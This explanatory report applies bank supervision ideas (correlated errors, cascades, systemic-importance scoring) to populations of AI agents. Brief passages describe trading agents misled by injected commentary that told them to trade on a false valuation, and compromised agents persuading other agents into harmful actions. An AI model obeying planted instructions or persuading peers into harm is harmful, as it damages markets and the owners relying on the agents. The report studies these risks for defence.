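# Macroprudential regulation for AI agents: borrowing bank supervision to manage systemic risk

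## Bank supervision, systemic risk and AI agents

Macroprudential regulation is oversight of the financial system as a whole, which supplements the supervision of individual firms. The United States, the European Union and Britain all set up bodies to do this after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, when institutions that supervisors had rated as sound got into trouble at the same time. Some researchers now ask whether a similar regime would suit AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with software tools, planning, acting and reacting to results with limited human review. Companies and individuals are already using agents, many of them built on the same few models, and agents with different owners have begun to interact.

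### How banks fail, alone and together

A bank owns loans and securities, which are its assets, and pays for them mostly with deposits and short-term borrowing. The rest of the money comes from its owners and is its capital. If a bank has $100 of assets, $94 of deposits and $6 of capital, a $7 fall in the value of its assets makes it insolvent, because it then owes more than it owns.

A bank can also fail while its loans are good. Depositors can withdraw their money on any day, but borrowers repay mortgages over decades, and the bank keeps only a small part of its deposits in cash. Once withdrawals exceed that cash, the bank has to borrow or sell assets quickly, and a hurried sale usually fetches a low price. The shortage of cash then causes a loss, which reduces the bank's capital.

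When a car maker fails, its competitors tend to gain its customers, but a failing bank more often harms other banks. *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues, 2009) explains why. Banks lend to and trade with one another far more than hotels or steel mills do, so a failed bank leaves other banks with unpaid debts. Its forced sales also push down market prices, and every bank that holds the same assets must then write down their value. Depositors who see one bank fail also start to worry about their own, especially if the two banks are similar. The collapse of Glitnir in Iceland quickly brought down Landsbanki and Kaupthing, but a bank that fails because of one trader's fraud, as Barings did in 1995, gives depositors elsewhere much less reason to withdraw their money.

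Contagion is the name for this spread of failure from one participant to others through their connections. A common exposure is a different hazard, in which many participants depend on the same thing, such as house prices, and one fault hits all of them at once even if they have never done business together. Systemic risk covers both. It is the risk that a shared shock or a spreading failure disables the system, and not only one participant. (The EU's AI Act uses the phrase differently, for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.)

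### What supervisors missed before 2008

Before the crisis, financial firms had packaged risky American mortgages into securities and sold them around the world. Officials believed that this had spread the risk, but the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, concluded that it had concentrated the risk. When two hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in 2007, officials thought they were a special case, although many other funds had the same exposure. A month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what exposures Lehman's derivatives contracts had created.

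Lehman's own weakness was visible in its accounts, which showed $26 billion of equity under $639 billion of assets, according to stories.finance's *Why Lehman Brothers Failed When It Did*, written by a contributor to the bankruptcy examiner's report. A fall of about 4 percent in asset values would have wiped out the equity, and borrowing on that scale was not unusual among securities firms. It was much harder to see who would suffer next. Money market funds, which many investors treated as a substitute for a bank account, held Lehman's commercial paper (short-term corporate debt), and one of them, the Reserve Primary Fund, took losses on it. Investors ran from such funds and the commercial paper market seized up, which caused trouble for General Motors. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, described this chain of events to the inquiry in remarks that Crane Data,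 a publisher on money market funds, reproduced.

Brunnermeier and colleagues borrow a simplified example from the economist Martin Hellwig, in which a careful examiner could inspect every bank in a lending chain and find little wrong. A customer deposits money with bank 1, repayable on demand. Bank 1 lends the money to bank 2 for one week, bank 2 lends it to bank 3 for two weeks, and so on through many banks, until the last one lends it to a business for many weeks. Each bank has to repay the money only a week before it is due to get it back, but the system as a whole has tied up for months money that the depositor can demand today.

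Supervisors lacked a view of the whole system, but that alone does not explain the crisis. The Commission's majority also found that they had ample powers and chose not to use them, so a wider view would not have guaranteed action. In *Dissenting Statement*, three other commissioners, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, objected that a credit bubble had appeared in Europe as well as in the United States, and that failings particular to American regulation therefore could not be the main explanation.

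### From single banks to the system

Microprudential supervisors assess whether each institution is sound, while macroprudential supervisors assess whether the system can withstand shocks without its institutions failing together. Bernanke (2011), in *Implementing a macroprudential approach to supervision and regulation*, described an examiner who finds that a firm relies heavily on short-term borrowing. The implications for the system depend on facts outside the firm: whether similar firms do the same, whether they all borrow from the same few lenders, and what they would be forced to sell if the lenders withdrew. He added that supervisors still need the firm-by-firm work because any wider view depends on the knowledge it provides.

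The distinction between microprudential and macroprudential supervision predates the 2008 financial crisis. In *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, Borio (2003) deliberately described the two as pure types, although real supervisors combine them.

| | Microprudential | Macroprudential |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate aim | Limit distress at individual institutions | Limit distress across the financial system |
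| Ultimate aim | Protect depositors and investors | Avoid lost output in the economy |
| Source of risk | Outside the institutions | Partly the institutions' own behaviour |
| Similar exposures across firms | Irrelevant | Important |
| Setting of rules | Upward from each firm's risks | Downward from the risk to the whole |

An example from *A Macroprudential Approach to Financial Regulation* (Hanson, Kashyap and Stein, 2011) illustrates the "source of risk" row, which is the least intuitive. A bank has $100 of assets, and its regulator checks it once a quarter. In 99.5 percent of quarters the assets lose no more than 6 percent of their value, so $6 of capital keeps the chance of failure to 0.5 percent. If the bank loses $2, it has only $4 of capital left. To get back to 6 percent, it can either raise $2 from investors or cut its assets to $66.67, so that $4 is enough.

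A microprudential regulator does not mind whether a bank restores its capital ratio by raising capital or by selling assets. If only one bank is in trouble, selling is harmless, because healthier banks can buy the assets and make the loans it no longer makes. But suppose every bank loses $2, leaving each with $4 of capital, and each shrinks to $66.67 of assets to keep its capital ratio at 6 percent. With few buyers, prices drop. If they fall by 3 percent, each bank loses another $2 on the assets it kept, has $2 of capital left, and must shrink again to $33.33. Although each bank acted prudently, their combined selling caused the further losses they were trying to guard against.

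The regulator also cannot count on banks to raise new capital instead of shrinking. Hanson, Kashyap and Stein point out that when a bank is already in distress, much of the benefit of new capital goes to its creditors, so shareholders prefer to shrink the bank. In good times, banks hold too little capital because debt is cheaper and because no bank pays for the damage its forced sales would do to others.

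Diversification can also make each bank look safer while making the system more fragile. Banks that each specialise in something different are individually risky but unlikely to fail together. If they all spread their money over the same broad mix instead, a joint failure becomes more likely.

The tools that supervisors use against these dangers include the following.

- Designation marks certain firms as systemically important, meaning that their failure would seriously damage the rest of the system, and places stricter rules on them.
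- Reporting rules oblige firms to disclose what they owe and own, so that supervisors can map the connections.
- A stress test asks whether a bank, or the whole system, would survive a severe but plausible scenario.
- A capital buffer is funding from owners that absorbs losses before creditors lose money, and some buffers rise in a boom so that banks can draw on them in a slump.
- A liquidity buffer is a stock of cash and easily sold assets for meeting sudden withdrawals.
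- A central counterparty, or clearing house, becomes buyer to every seller and seller to every buyer, and so carries the risk that one of them defaults.
- A circuit breaker slows or halts trading automatically when prices cross a set threshold.
- Oversight of critical third parties extends supervision to technology suppliers on which many financial firms rely.
- A system-wide body, such as the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the United States or the European Systemic Risk Board, looks for dangers that fall between the specialised regulators.

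It is debatable how new macroprudential regulation is. Kress and Zhang (2024) argue that its main tools are enlarged versions of the old firm-by-firm ones, and that the panic after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 showed how easily such tools overlook connections between firms. Anyone applying this approach to AI agents would be borrowing one that is still unfinished in finance.

### AI agents and where they meet

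*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the loop that makes a system an agent. The model plans a step, and the surrounding software carries it out with whatever tools it has. The result then goes back to the model and the cycle repeats, whereas a chatbot that only answers questions has no such loop.

Finance has long used automatic traders. *Intelligent financial system* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024) links even the simple rule-based programs of the 1980s to herding and cascades of selling, as in the US stock market crash of 1987. The newer agents are much more general and can analyse data, write and test code, and create further agents.

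Agents with different owners need a shared channel to deal with each other. A tool protocol is a common format that agents use to call outside software, such as a database or a booking service. An agent-to-agent protocol is a common format for messages between agents, such as a buyer's agent asking a seller's agent for a price. A marketplace brings agents together under one set of rules, and a payment service lets them pay each other. Agents can also affect one another without exchanging messages, for instance by editing the same file. An agent ecosystem consists of many interacting agents with different owners, together with the models, protocols, tools and platforms they share. A node is any part of the ecosystem that other parts depend on.

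By mid-2026, companies were using agents in two main ways, according to Reid and colleagues, who consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. Inside organisations, agents wrote code, did research or arranged schedules, and staff or software checked the output. For customers, companies ran tightly restricted agents that processed documents or answered queries from a handbook. Hardly anyone was deliberately connecting agents across business functions. The main exception was coding agents, which already handed parts of a task to parallel "worker" agents, but these were all controlled by one owner. Looser contact between agents with different owners was coming from consumers, whose general-purpose agents, such as OpenClaw, had started using companies' customer services.

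That picture comes from conversations with a selection of firms, so it shows what deployment looks like but not how widespread it is. The available percentages are older and don't separate agents from other AI. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, cites a survey in which 13 percent of EU companies outside finance used some form of AI in 2024, up from 8 percent a year earlier. Among insurers surveyed in 2024, half used AI in non-life business and 24 percent in life insurance. Because the field changes so fast, these figures are a poor guide to late 2026.

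AI agents that never exchange a message can still fail on the same day if they run on the same faulty model. Thousands of companies already use AI that traces back to a very small number of providers, as Cecchetti and colleagues note. Ordinary software has failed in a similar way. In July 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows machines around the world. For now, the case for looking at the whole population of agents therefore rests more on their shared models and providers than on their interactions.

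### Agents in finance and agents everywhere

This topic raises two separate questions. The first is how financial regulators should handle AI agents in finance, where agents may trade, lend or move money. The second is whether the tools of financial regulation suit agents in every sector, from shopping to hospital administration. Most of the evidence concerns finance, and it does not automatically apply elsewhere, because financial supervisors already have licensed firms to oversee, regular reports and the legal power to demand more capital.

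Even within finance, researchers disagree about whether existing macroprudential tools can manage the risks of AI. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) warns that many institutions rely on the same suppliers of models, data and cloud computing, so a fault in a shared component may spread through the system. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) models this risk mathematically and finds that it comes more from the whole population of agents built on one foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt) than from any single firm's use of it. Both papers describe what could happen rather than document an actual crisis. Cecchetti and colleagues think, with qualifications, that the existing tools can cope with AI in finance if supervisors refine them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) is less confident, arguing that those tools address human failure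 rather than failures that emerge from agents' interactions.

The same work extends the concern beyond finance, to agents that decide when to share personal data and to content-monitoring systems that converge on the same mistaken view of what to block. In these settings, nobody can raise a capital ratio or temporarily close a market, so tools that work on trading agents may not apply.

Banks and agents differ in speed, opacity and ownership, and these differences affect every supervisory tool. The regulator in the worked example reviewed its bank once a quarter, but a failure among agents can spread faster than a person can intervene. A bank's debts are at least recorded, whereas the developers of an AI system may not accurately understand how it behaves. A bank is a licensed company whose shareholders stand to lose their money, while a single agent may combine one company's model, another's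 platform and a customer's instructions.

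## Why checking each agent separately may not be enough

The case for supervising AI agents as a population is a chain of five claims:

1. Many agents share models, tools or data.
2. Their errors therefore coincide.
3. Connections between agents spread failures.
4. No owner bears the full cost of the harm that its agents pass on to others.
5. Someone must therefore oversee the whole.

Each claim is open to dispute. Several experiments show that AI models err together, but the work on how failures spread between agents is mostly theoretical.

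### Shared models, tools and data

Agents can share designs and data as well as relying on the same few models. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, point out that builders of trading agents copy a few published designs and connect them to the same news feeds. The brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026, although that figure does not show how many of the agents run on the same model.

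One objection is that people and firms in finance were already alike before AI. Cecchetti and colleagues concede that finance professionals learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and that four suppliers hold more than half the market for financial risk management systems. Sharing a model also has a benefit, because one repair fixes every agent that uses it. To justify new supervision, AI would have to make people and firms more alike than they already are. Cecchetti and colleagues think it may do so by making reactions to news more uniform, but they do not measure this effect.

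### How far errors coincide

If 1,000 agents each have a 1 percent chance of failing on any given day, and the failures are independent, about 10 agents fail each day, give or take 3, and a day with 30 failures practically never happens. If all 1,000 instead have the same hidden fault, which appears on 1 percent of days, they all fail together on those days and none fail on the others.

The average is 10 failures a day in both cases. An inspector who tests agents one by one will find the same 1 percent failure rate in both populations, and so cannot tell them apart. The difference matters because a company that can cover for 10 missing agents every day may not survive a day when all of them fail.

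Most real populations lie somewhere in between. A standard formula converts a group of agents whose errors are correlated into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of agents and r is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (they always fail together). Even a weak correlation of 0.1 makes the 1,000 agents equivalent to about 10 independent ones, and raises the typical deviation from the daily average from about 3 failures to about 32. Adding agents hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

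In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured r for a group of AI forecasters built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind today's agents. The forecasters were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They traded in a small prediction market, where traders buy shares in the answer they favour and the price shows the group's opinion. Each question had one true and one false answer. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70, so the effective number was 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4. The market chose the right answer 67.6 percent of the time, slightly less often than one copy working alone (70.2 percent). Increasing the number of agents from 5 to 40 did not improve the results.

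Training is part of the cause. Developers usually finish a model with preference optimisation, which adjusts it towards answers people prefer. Begin and colleagues compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model, from before and after this stage and found that the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80. Correlation was lower between models from different families, at 0.40, but at that level ten agents are equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. The models were mostly small, and the questions came from a test about popular misconceptions, where shared errors are probably more common than in ordinary work.

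Larger models can also agree closely. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily Buy and Sell calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. However, when all three gave a call on the same stock, they all chose Buy at least 95 percent of the time. Models that make the same call are right or wrong together, so the high correlation reflects a shared preference for buying more than any similarity in how the models reason.

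### When acting alike helps, and when it hurts

Agents that act alike do no harm if they are right. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated trading and divided each agent's trades into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder that reflects everything else influencing the agent. The remainders cancel out in a large market if they are independent, but if they are correlated, some of the error remains however many agents take part.

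They first gave seven models 64 trading situations, which differed in the gap between price and value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. They then removed the part of each response that the gap explained and compared what was left for all 21 pairs of models. Pairs that scored higher on tests of general ability acted more alike, but coming from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging over an unlimited number of such models would remove only about half of a single model's variation, so by the earlier formula they are equivalent to about two independent models.

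The market simulation had one asset, whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. A market maker quoted prices, and the other participants were either random traders or copies of a single AI model. Ross and colleagues repeated the simulation with three models, raising the AI share in steps from zero to the whole market.

When the agents had accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as the AI share grew. The agents all noticed the same gap between price and value and traded to close it, so their similarity was useful. The most capable of the three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, left the largest pricing error in this test because it traded most cautiously.

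Then every agent received eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When AI agents made up the whole market, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. When the true value jumped, the agents concluded that the asset was overpriced and sold it. Sonnet traded in the right direction only 42 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent when the commentary was neutral. Random traders did better because their mistakes cancelled out, while the agents all made the same mistake.

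The experiment clearly shows that shared misinformation can turn helpful agents into harmful ones. Its evidence that better models create riskier markets is weaker. The link between ability and similarity comes from comparing seven models, but each simulated market contained copies of a single model, which would have acted alike at any level of ability. The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower estimate, so some of the damage may have come from agents following instructions. Ross and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds outside finance.

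Other simulations had mixed results. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the smallest of three models produced the most efficient auctions, which is consistent with the idea that more capable models do not automatically make better markets. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) tested whether mixing models would prevent price bubbles. Some pairings reduced bubbles, but in others the bubble-prone model seemed to lead the more rational one to overpay.

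### How failures spread

Failures can also travel between agents that have no fault in common. One agent may write a wrong figure into a shared file, for example, and another may place an order based on it. The branching ratio, b, is the average number of further agents that each failing agent causes to fail. One initial failure leads to b more, those lead to b × b more, and so on. As long as b is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is:

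1 + b + b² + b³ + … = 1 / (1 − b)

Raising b from 0.5 to 0.9 less than doubles it but increases the expected cascade fivefold, from 2 failures to 10. Once b exceeds 1, a single failure can reach a large part of the population.

Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve researchers, apply this mathematics to agents in chapter 2 of *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. In their model, b is the number of connections per agent multiplied by the chance that a failure crosses each one, so ten connections with a 5 percent chance each give a b of 0.5. If b is 2, a large outbreak reaches about 80 percent of the agents. Dividing the agents into four isolated blocks limits it to 20 percent if the failure starts in only one block, but an attacker who can start a failure in every block can still reach 80 percent.

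They also distinguish persuasion from technical routes, such as shared passwords and tools. An agent under an attacker's control can ask another agent to do something harmful and give a plausible reason, and the second agent then acts with its own legitimate permissions. Suppose technical routes contribute 0.8 to the branching ratio and persuasion contributes 0.4. The total is 1.2, and an outbreak reaches 31 percent of the agents. Security reviewers who checked only passwords and tools would have found 0.8 and declared the system safe.

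Nobody has measured b for a real population of agents with different owners. Since companies had barely begun to connect their agents by mid-2026, b may be very low between companies. A failing agent may also stop, or software may catch its mistake before anyone relies on it. The exact threshold depends on Nagaraj and Lee's assumption that the network is random.

### Losses that a larger fleet does not dilute

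An insurer with many unrelated customers can predict its total claims fairly well. Nagaraj and Lee ask whether the total harm from a fleet, their word for a population of agents, is similarly predictable. In their example, each agent's own mistakes cause 0.15 units of harm on average. A fault in the shared model occurs in 3 percent of episodes and adds 1 unit of harm for every agent. The average harm per agent is therefore 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18 units.

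They then look at the worst 5 percent of episodes. In a large fleet, individual mistakes average out, so the bad episodes are those in which the shared fault occurs. These make up three-fifths of the worst 5 percent, and the average loss across that 5 percent is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. It stays at about 0.75 however many agents join the fleet. Without the shared fault, it would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew.

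Agents that share no model or tool can still acquire a common exposure from the way they treat one another. Suppose each agent copies part of its peers' average behaviour. If the copied share is constant, losses are higher but still predictable. Now suppose agents copy 10 percent in normal conditions and 60 percent in the 3 percent of episodes that are stressful, so that they all copy each other more at the same time. The average loss per agent is then about 0.17 in normal episodes and 0.375 in stressful ones. Over the worst 5 percent of episodes it is 0.29, regardless of the size of the fleet.

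Nagaraj and Lee chose all of these parameters for illustration and did not estimate them from data. They note that the most important ones would have to be estimated from fleet-wide failures, of which there may have been only one or none. Experiments on herding have not yet tested the conjecture that agents defer more under stress. The results show how a danger could arise, but not how large it would be.

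### What the argument looks like in finance

Within finance, there is a longer tradition of asking where systemic risk comes from. In December 2025, Cecchetti and colleagues, writing for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, matched the features of AI with five known sources:

- Liquidity mismatches, where firms owe money at short notice but hold assets that are hard to sell.
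- Common exposures.
- Interconnectedness.
- A lack of substitutes for critical services.
- Leverage, meaning heavy reliance on debt.

Cecchetti and colleagues single out five features of AI in a shorter version from January 2026.

| Feature of AI | How it could add to systemic risk in finance |
|---|---|
| Monitoring challenges | Links between firms stay hidden, and a missing substitute comes to light only in a crisis |
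| Concentration and entry barriers | A few providers become hubs, and their customers cannot easily switch when one is in trouble |
| Model uniformity | Firms build up similar exposures and react to shocks in the same way |
| Overreliance and excessive trust | Users follow the same outputs, then abandon them together when an error emerges |
| Speed | Reactions to a shock are faster, and a process that goes wrong is harder to stop |

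Cecchetti and colleagues link monitoring challenges to all five sources, and provider concentration and model uniformity to four each. These are expert judgements about whether a link exists, and they do not rank the links by strength. The researchers have qualified confidence in existing tools, but they add that provider concentration and model uniformity may require fundamental changes beyond today's rules for banks.

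Only part of this mapping applies to agents in other sectors. Liquidity mismatches and leverage are features of balance sheets, and an agent that schedules hospital appointments has neither. Common exposures, interconnectedness and a lack of substitutes can occur wherever many people depend on the same service.

### Who pays for the harm

Even if failures coincide and spread, owners might prevent them without being told to, but they have less reason to do so when the losses fall on others. Suppose each failure costs the failing agent's owner $100, the branching ratio is 0.9, and the cascade hits only other people's agents. One initial failure then causes an expected $1,000 of damage, of which the first owner loses only $100. Spending $300 to prevent it would save the owners as a group an expected $700, but would leave the first owner $200 worse off if that owner paid for it alone.

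The choice of model creates a similar problem. Ross and colleagues note that each company has reason to use the most capable model available, even if the whole population of agents would be safer with a mixture. A company that chose a weaker model to add variety would alone give up capability, while its competitors would share the safety benefit.

This reasoning does not apply when all the agents in a cascade have the same owner, who already has good reason to keep failures from spreading. The problem of owners not bearing the harm their agents cause will grow only as agents with different owners come to depend on each other.

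### Liability, competition and safer agents

Critics of system-wide supervision can argue that courts could simply make the owner in the example pay the full $1,000, which would make the $300 worth spending. But it is hard to know whom to hold liable. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, by Reed and colleagues, explains that a model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while the customer knows the use but may not know the weaknesses. Companies that adapt the model for customers add further risks. Legal responsibility for a machine usually depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm, and here nobody has all the relevant information. Reed and colleagues would keep the firm that uses the AI primarily responsible, but divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge and control. That would improve incentives, although victims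 of a cascade would still have to trace it back through several companies' systems. A fault in a popular model is easier to trace, but the total damage could be more than its developer can pay.

Competition policy could reduce dependence on a few providers, but it would not necessarily produce models that make different errors. Begin and colleagues found that mixing model families lowered the correlation between errors, compared with running copies of one model. But Ross and colleagues found that capable models resembled each other even when different companies had made them. A second model is therefore better than another copy of the first, but buying it from a different company may add little variety. Changing models also does not help when every agent reads the same false news.

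The best evidence for relying on safer individual agents comes from Wang and Saxena. They examined 15 published designs for trading agents. Seven had public code, and none of those seven enforced a loss limit or a cap on holdings outside the AI model. They also showed a fake headline to three recent models, and all three sold their entire holding. In a simulated market, 400 agents that behaved this way caused a crash in every run. The effect disappeared when Wang and Saxena added hard loss limits and an automatic freeze on orders, both of which acted without waiting for the model to respond.

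Ordinary safety rules for each agent can therefore remove a danger to the whole market, at least in a simulation. In the equations in Nagaraj and Lee's chapter, taking a dangerous permission away from the agents also lowers the loss floor for irreversible harm, even if they all share a model. But Wang and Saxena discovered the crash only by letting hundreds of agents trade together. Testing one agent would have revealed only one hasty sale. The limits may apply to single agents, but someone has to study the population to find out which ones are necessary and how strict they should be.

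This someone need not be a regulator. Begin and colleagues suggest that prediction-market platforms could monitor the effective number of independent forecasters, and Ross and colleagues call for audits of how similarly models behave. A university or an industry body could run such audits if companies cooperated. A public supervisor becomes necessary if companies refuse to share the data, or if the limits cost each owner more than that owner would gain from them. But a supervisor could also add to the problem, because a detailed rulebook could make agents even more similar. Cecchetti and colleagues include the pursuit of best practice among the reasons risk managers already react alike.

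## Deciding which systems are systemically important

A supervisor with limited staff has to decide which parts of an agent ecosystem need the closest attention. Bank supervisors faced the same problem after 2008, and they now rank large banks every year by how much damage each one's failure would do. European and British law already contains several tests for identifying important AI models or technology suppliers, but lawmakers wrote them for narrower purposes than overseeing agents in every sector.

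### How supervisors score banks

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of the rulebook that banking supervisors from the main financial centres have agreed, gives equal weight to five categories:

- Size: the bank's total exposures, which are roughly everything it owns or has promised to lend.
- Interconnectedness: what it has lent to and borrowed from other financial firms, and the securities it has issued.
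- Substitutability: its share of services that customers would struggle to get elsewhere, such as processing payments and safekeeping securities.
- Complexity: its holdings of derivatives and of assets with no market price, which would make it slow and expensive to wind down.
- Cross-border activity: its claims and debts in other countries.

Each indicator measures a bank's share of the total for a sample made up of the world's 75 largest banks and a few others. A bank with 3 percent of the sample's total exposures scores 300 basis points (hundredths of a percent) for size. Its overall score is the average of its five category scores, and a score of 130 or more makes it a global systemically important bank. With exactly 75 banks in the sample, the average score would be about 133, so the cutoff is close to the average for a very large bank.

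The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely it is to fail, so a cautious bank can score higher than a reckless one. Supervisors may override the formula only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence.

Banks above the cutoff must hold extra capital, set as a percentage of their risk-weighted assets. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* page lists the current bands. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published the latest list of banks on 25 November 2026. The Chinese business news service 第一财经 reported how many banks are in each bucket in *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026).

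| Bucket | Score (basis points) | Extra capital | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |

The same 29 banks were on the list in 2025, and only two changed bucket. The surcharge for BNP Paribas rises to 2 percent and that for the Japanese bank MUFG falls to 1 percent, according to *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (Walker, 2026). Regulators deliberately leave the top bucket empty to show the largest banks the higher surcharge they would face if they grew further.

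One way to set the surcharge is to equalise expected damage across banks, as the Basel Committee did when it first worked out a range. Suppose one bank's failure would do three times as much damage as that of the largest bank below the cutoff. If extra capital makes the first bank one-third as likely to fail as the second, the expected damage from the two is the same.

### Translating the categories

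Size is harder to measure for agents than for banks because agents have no common unit like the euro. A supervisor could count agents or tasks, or measure computing power, but a million agents that draft emails may matter less than a thousand that approve payments. The value of agents' decisions would be a better measure, but the data would be much harder to collect.

Interconnectedness is easier to translate. It becomes the number of nodes that rely on a given node and the number it relies on. Cross-border activity becomes the share of users in other countries. Complexity, which for a bank means the time needed to wind it down, could become the time needed to find and repair a fault.

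To judge substitutability, a supervisor would want to know how quickly users could switch to another provider and how much work they would lose in the meantime. Market share is a poor guide to either. A provider with 30 percent of the market would do little harm by failing if its customers could move to a competitor within minutes. But the competitors would also need spare capacity. If they serve the other 70 percent, taking on all the stranded customers would raise their load by about 43 percent.

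Customers also have to notice that they should switch. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, describes silent degradation, in which a model keeps answering on time and in the right format while its answers get worse. A monitoring system that checks only whether the service responds will miss this. Shelby proposes that financial firms classify each AI system they use both by how critical it is and by how easily they could replace it, two properties that market share doesn't distinguish.

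The formula also fails to register growth across the whole market, because every score is a share. The total exposures of the sampled banks rose from €66 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112 trillion at the end of 2024, and that growth alone moved no bank closer to the cutoff. If companies came to use every AI provider twice as much, a failure could do about twice the damage, but no provider's score would change. The bank cutoff of 130 would also be too low for AI. In a market with ten model providers, the average score would be 1,000, so nearly all of them would exceed it. An absolute threshold, such as a set number of hospitals or payment firms that could not operate without a node, would avoid both problems.

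### What to designate

The Basel Committee scores a whole banking group, including its subsidiaries. In an agent ecosystem, at least six kinds of entity could be scored, and they fail in different ways.

| Node | How its failure would reach others | Who could carry legal duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A flaw gives all its users the same wrong answers | The developer, but not for copies that others run |
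| Provider | An outage or withdrawal of access stops its customers' agents | The company |
| Agent platform | A bad update or permission setting affects every agent on it | The company that operates it |
| Protocol | A security hole exposes every system that uses the format | At most, the group that maintains it |
| Registry (a directory where agents find and verify one another) | Agents cannot find partners, or they trust impostors | The operator, which may be very small |
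| Payment service | Agents cannot pay, or they pay the wrong party | The operator, often already a licensed financial firm |

The most important distinction is between a model and its provider. When a provider's servers go down, companies that run the same model on their own machines can carry on, but a hidden flaw in the model affects every copy, whoever runs it. Designating the provider therefore deals with outages, but to deal with flaws the supervisor also has to track the model. Tracking models is difficult when developers replace them every few months, and harder with open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer can't recall.

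Protocols raise a different problem, because a supervisor cannot impose duties on a technical standard. It could designate the organisation that maintains the protocol, or the most widely used software that implements it, but volunteers may run either. In that case, public money for security work might help more than a legal duty. A supervisor should first identify the function that others cannot do without, and then look for an organisation able to protect it.

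### What an average hides

Suppose a supervisor applies the bank formula to a large model provider and a small agent registry. The shares below are invented.

| Category | Provider | Registry |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 30% | 1% |
| Interconnectedness | 20% | 45% |
| Substitutability | 10% | 50% |
| Complexity | 10% | 2% |
| Cross-border activity | 30% | 2% |
| Simple average | 20% | 20% |

The provider and the registry have the same average score, even though the provider is big and fairly easy to replace, while the registry is tiny and handles almost half the ecosystem's connections. Averaging lets a point of size offset a point of substitutability. In a real failure, those two factors multiply, so a node does great harm when many others depend on it and have no alternative.

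The actual Basel rules would rank the registry even lower. In 2013, the Basel Committee found that the substitutability category was affecting banks that dominate payments, underwriting or safekeeping more than intended, so it capped that category at 5 percent. With the cap, the provider scores 19 percent and the registry 11 percent. A rule that suits large banks would thus give less weight to how hard the registry is to replace, which is what makes it dangerous. The Committee has said it wants to find an alternative so that it can remove the cap.

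Financial regulators identify small but central companies without relying on the bank score. In 2012, the US Financial Stability Oversight Council designated eight payment and clearing companies as systemically important under a separate part of the law. An AI supervisor could likewise keep one list for large providers and another for shared infrastructure.

Regulators can also measure the network directly. DebtRank, which the physicist Stefano Battiston and colleagues introduced in 2012, estimates how much one bank's failure would damage the rest. The analyst gives each connection a strength between 0 and 1, based on the share of its capital that one bank would lose if the other failed, then simulates one bank's failure and calculates the losses along the connections. Each bank can pass on losses only once, so that loops do not inflate the total. The result is the share of the system's economic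 value that the failure puts in distress.

In a DebtRank calculation for agents, ability to work could take the place of capital. Suppose a provider runs 300 of 1,000 equally important agents. If it fails, those 300 switch to a backup model and lose 20 percent of their ability to work, which is equivalent to losing 60 agents. Another 200 agents depend on those 300 for 40 percent of their work, so each loses 8 percent (40 percent of 20 percent), equivalent to losing 16 more agents. The provider's DebtRank is therefore 76 out of 1,000, or 7.6 percent.

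Now suppose that 450 agents use the registry, have no alternative, and lose half their ability to work when it fails, which is equivalent to losing 225 agents. If 200 others depend on them in the same way as before, each loses 20 percent of its ability to work, which adds the equivalent of 40 more. The total is 265, so the registry's DebtRank is 26.5 percent, three and a half times the provider's.

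The ranking depends heavily on how easily agents can switch. If the backup providers had no spare capacity and the provider's 300 agents lost 90 percent of their ability to work, the provider's DebtRank would be 34.2 percent, making it the more dangerous node. A network measure is only as accurate as the estimates of how much each connection matters, and for agents those estimates would at first be guesses. A supervisor would probably do best to calculate the measure under several assumptions and designate any node that ranks high under at least one plausible assumption.

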